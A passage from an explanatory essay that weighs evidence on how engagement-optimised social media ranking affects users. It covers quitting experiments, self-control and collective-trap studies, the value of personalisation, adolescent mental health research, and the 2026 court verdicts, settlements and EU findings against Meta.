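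A change this small for each person could matter across a population, as in Rose's prevention paradox. If well-being follows a bell curve, raising everyone's by 0.06 SD would reduce the share in serious distress from, say, 5% to about 4.4%. That would mean about 1.4 million fewer people in serious distress among the 231 million people in the United States who used Facebook each month in 2020.

That total rests on several doubtful assumptions. People who wanted a lot of money to quit never took part. Participants knew they had quit and may have reported the improvement they expected. The study also took place in the weeks before a bitter election, which may be an unusually unpleasant time to be on Facebook.

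Even if the total is right, the ranking objective could account for much of it or almost none. The alternative rankers that Stray and colleagues tested left general well-being roughly unchanged, but the margin of error allows a gain of about 0.03 SD, or half the benefit of quitting Facebook. None of those rankers was designed to raise well-being directly, so one that was might do better.

The amount people wanted to be paid to quit Facebook for four weeks gives a very different total. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues multiplied the mean, $180, by 172 million US users and got about $31 billion in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. By this measure Facebook greatly benefits its users, even though people who quit felt slightly better.

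Both results can be true, since people also use Facebook to find events, follow the news and see photos of relatives. Some users may also have misjudged what they would miss. After a month off Facebook, users asked for up to 14% less money to quit again. Applying that reduction to everyone would still leave about $27 billion. Like the change in well-being, this figure covers the whole platform, and Facebook might provide most of that value with any reasonable ranker.

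### How much use reflects poor self-control?

A product's price is a poor guide to its value if people use it more than they think they should. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for such overuse among about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, tracking their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants received a tool that let them limit their use for the following day. Nobody paid them to use it, but their time on these apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who expected to stick to their plans without limits would have had no reason to set them.

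For about three weeks, the researchers paid another group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Someone who spends 150 minutes a day on these apps would spend about 104 with perfect self-control.

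The ranking objective does not cause all of the other 46 minutes. People also struggle to stop watching television, and a chronological feed on a phone can be tempting too. The 46 minutes may also have some value. But the estimate is a rough measure of the gap between impulse and reflection that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled.

### Platforms that users would pay to abolish

A second problem with prices arises when people join a platform mainly because everyone else is on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with more than 1,000 college students about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers asked how much money students would want if they left by themselves, and then how much they would want, or pay, if other students left too.

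| Average price for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment that users would make for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Payment that non-users would make for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The average user would need to be paid $59 to quit TikTok while everyone else stays. That amount is the value of escaping a loss that TikTok's popularity causes, though an economist who asked only this question would count it as a benefit of TikTok. Users would also pay $28 for a world without TikTok. If that world is valued at zero, being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$28 to them, and being the only one off it is worth $59 less, or −$87.

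Ordinary estimates of consumer benefit measure what each person would lose by giving up a product while everyone else keeps it. They leave out any harm the product does to people who don't use it. When Bursztyn and colleagues counted that harm, they found that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the platform existed.

The $31 billion estimate for Facebook comes from the same kind of question, so it could include some of this escape value. But TikTok's figures can't simply be subtracted from it, because Facebook's users are older and college students may feel more pressure to be where their friends are. Four weeks is also short compared with a permanent closure, in which people would lose their archives and contacts but have time to find other ways to meet.

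Most of this harm comes from the platform's existence and popularity. A messaging service without ranking could trap people in the same way. The findings are still relevant to proxy metrics because trapped users have good reason to return every day, which makes the platform's retention figures look excellent.

### What personalisation is worth

Platform owners say recommenders help people find things they like among thousands of options. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this adds to viewing on Netflix. They modelled how two million US subscribers chose among about 7,000 films and shows, then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones.

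Recommending titles at random would reduce engagement by 16%, and showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%. Ten years earlier, Netflix used matrix factorisation, which infers tastes from patterns in who watched what. Returning to that method would reduce engagement by 4%. Both matrix factorisation and showing the most popular titles would also concentrate viewing on fewer titles.

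The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly showed people more or fewer titles of certain kinds. The model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they switched to. Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why Netflix users who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than the average user who isn't. Existing taste explained 51.3% of the difference. Another 6.8% came from the effect a recommendation has on any user, and 41.9% from its larger effect on the users Netflix chooses. This is evidence against the idea that people simply watch whatever is on the screen. It doesn't show that they are glad they watched, because a recommender could also target people who find a title hard to resist.

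Because these comparisons keep the platform and change only the recommender, they come closer than the quitting experiments to isolating the effect of ranking. But they measure engagement, so they can't show when it differs from what viewers want. For a similar reason, Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users. They expect higher retention to reflect greater benefit, but say the size of the benefit depends on why people watch more. Netflix also charges a subscription, so it has less reason than an ad-funded platform to want an extra hour of viewing from someone who will stay anyway.

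The evidence about benefit is better for online shopping. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024), Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov analysed a large experiment in which an online retailer randomly gave some shoppers a personalised list of products and others a list of bestsellers. Shoppers with the personalised list searched more and bought more.

The researchers then used a model of how people search to estimate how much shoppers gained and what the retailer's ranking favoured. The ranking gave some weight to profit, which a shopper would not have chosen, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus compared with the bestseller list. This is one of the few studies to estimate a real product's objective separately from its overall effect.

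The estimate depends on revealed preference, meaning the researchers inferred shoppers' gains from what they clicked on and bought. This is more reasonable for furniture than for short videos, because people who buy a sofa usually compare several, spend their own money and can return it.

### The dispute over adolescent mental health

The largest claims of harm concern teenagers. The share of US high-school students who told a government survey that they felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause. Part of his evidence is that the rise began as they became common.

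Some of the best evidence for a causal effect on mental health comes from Facebook's early history. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's staged opening to colleges between 2004 and 2006 to compare students who had gained access with students who were still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, roughly a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. The results suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

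Almost none of this effect can have come from a modern engagement ranker, because Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006. Before then, students looked up one another's profiles. If the estimate is right, a social network can harm mental health without optimising a feed for engagement. Such a feed may have made the problem worse since, but the study can't show that.

Few experiments involve children. In a Danish trial, Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) asked families to cut leisure screen time to three hours a week per person for two weeks. These parents reported fewer emotional and social difficulties in their children than parents in the comparison group did. But the parents knew which group they were in, and the cut applied to all screens, including television and games.

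Sceptics reply that the overall evidence is weak. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on reducing social media use and found an average effect on mental health indistinguishable from zero. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Correlations in surveys are often tiny. Orben and Przybylski compared the link between adolescents' technology use and well-being with the link between eating potatoes and well-being, and found both were very small.

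Researchers also disagree about the trend itself. Corredor-Waldron and Currie (2024) found that changes in how hospitals screened patients and coded records accounted for much of the rise in recorded suicide-related visits among young people in New Jersey. Such changes can't explain why more teenagers describe themselves as hopeless in an anonymous survey, though a greater willingness to talk about mental health might.

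Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object to how Ferguson combined the experiments. Many lasted a week or less, and people who have just quit may feel worse because they miss the platform. Haidt and Rausch found more benefit in the longer experiments. The quitting studies of 2018 and 2020 fit that pattern, since both lasted at least four weeks and found small improvements, but their participants were adults.

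A deeper objection is that an experiment on individuals can't test what happens when a whole school quits a platform. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends, but this might not happen if everyone else quits too. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study expected to be better off if everyone quit. Researchers could test this by assigning whole schools to go without a platform for a year. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, is an imperfect substitute because it has no randomly chosen comparison group.

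The evidence is therefore consistent with a small average harm and doesn't rule out severe harm to some teenagers. It gives little indication of how much of either harm comes from the feed's objective.

### What the courts have decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman named Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she testified that she constantly compared herself with others, developed depression and body dysmorphia, and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had.

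The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. The judge rejected requests for a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

#### What a verdict establishes

A civil jury decides whether a claim about particular people is more likely true than not. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the platforms was a "substantial factor" in her problems, and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. It did not have to find that the platforms had created her problems, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause or the main one. The companies' lawyers pointed to abuse in her home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor,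 but the jury could accept both points and still find against the companies.

The verdict is not an estimate of how many other people the platforms have harmed. The case was a test for about 2,000 others, but each of those plaintiffs has a different history. Lawyers also choose test cases partly to learn about the rest, so we can't treat Kaley's experience as the average user's.

The verdict also does not separate the effect of the ranking objective from that of other features. Kaley's lawyers attacked infinite scroll, notifications, autoplay and beauty filters together, partly because a US law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Some of these features help a company raise viewing time, but a beauty filter could harm someone on a platform that never measured engagement.

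The jury also concluded that the companies deliberately built their apps to be addictive and that executives knew of the danger. If so, at least part of the harm was exploitation. A line in internal documents, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", describes a plan to recruit children rather than an unforeseen effect of a metric.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. He asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. They may keep using it because they struggle to stop (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song) or because they fear being left out (Bursztyn and colleagues).

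The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from predators. That sum is much larger than Kaley's award, but it was mostly for deception, so it does not measure how much harm comes from optimising a proxy.

#### The trial that ended in a settlement

Several later cases ended without a verdict. In July a Florida teenager dropped a lawsuit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

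In a larger trial that opened in Oakland in August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing addictive features for children and hiding the dangers. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their well-being. Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that on 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

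The $17 billion reflects what each side thought it might win or lose by continuing the case, so it is not an estimate of harm. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The sum equals about three months of Meta's profit. Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion.

In a settlement with states, Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). It will also stop push notifications during school hours, turn off autoplay by default and restrict displays of likes. These measures do not change the ranking objective. The closest measure to such a change requires Meta to offer a home feed that isn't personalised, which users must opt into.

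Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, called this a "major missed opportunity" in an interview for *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). She said that few people change default settings and many dislike chronological feeds. She would have preferred a feed based on topics and people that users select.

*Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, tried the chronological option, found it boring and returned to the algorithmic feed. Magid said the algorithm benefited him in some ways, but teenagers had told him that their feeds contained misogyny, homophobia and racism. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it fits the mixed results of Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit.

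If Meta released data from before and after the changes, researchers could learn whether teenagers' well-being improves. They would still have trouble telling which change was responsible, because the company is making so many at once. Introducing the changes in a different order in different states would help separate their effects.

#### The European finding

The European Commission came closer to challenging the recommender's objective itself. On 10 July 2026, it preliminarily found Facebook and Instagram in breach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

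The Commission reviewed Meta's internal data and scientific research, and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction. It concluded that Meta had not properly considered how optimising features such as Reels could lead to compulsive use, and that teenagers could easily dismiss the time-management tools. The finding concerns whether Meta did enough to assess and limit a risk, and includes no estimate of how many people the recommender has harmed or how severely.

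Meta can still respond, and the Commission says the preliminary finding does not prejudge the outcome. In a final decision, the Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and argues that the announcement makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

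#### Is "addiction" the right word?

Some of the scientific criticism concerns the premise that social media is addictive. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a commentary by a longtime critic of social media addiction lawsuits, draws on the work of Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi writes that "addiction" may be the right word for the small number of people who can't stop using social media despite serious damage to their lives, but she thinks it is the wrong word for the vast majority of users.

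Researchers disagree about this partly because no blood test or agreed set of symptoms exists for social media addiction. As in other addictions, compulsive users can lose control, feel something like withdrawal and continue despite harm. But much of the research relies on self-reports, and many heavy users show no serious impairment unless they already had other problems.

Techdirt treats Nesi's view as a reason to doubt the verdicts, and argues that broad restrictions would hurt the many young people whom social media helps. Nesi, however, argues that reserving the word "addict" for the few whose use is compulsive strengthens the case against platforms, because calling every user an addict shifts attention from the product's design to individual diagnoses.

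Her view is compatible with the Los Angeles verdict, since Kaley could be one of those few, but it is harder to reconcile with any total that multiplies Kaley's injuries by the number of teenagers on Instagram. To calculate a credible total, researchers would need to know how many users are compulsive, how badly they suffer and how many of them would have been fine with a different ranker. Meta could estimate the last number by giving randomly chosen heavy users a feed that gives less weight to predicted viewing time, and asking them months later whether they could stop when they wanted to.
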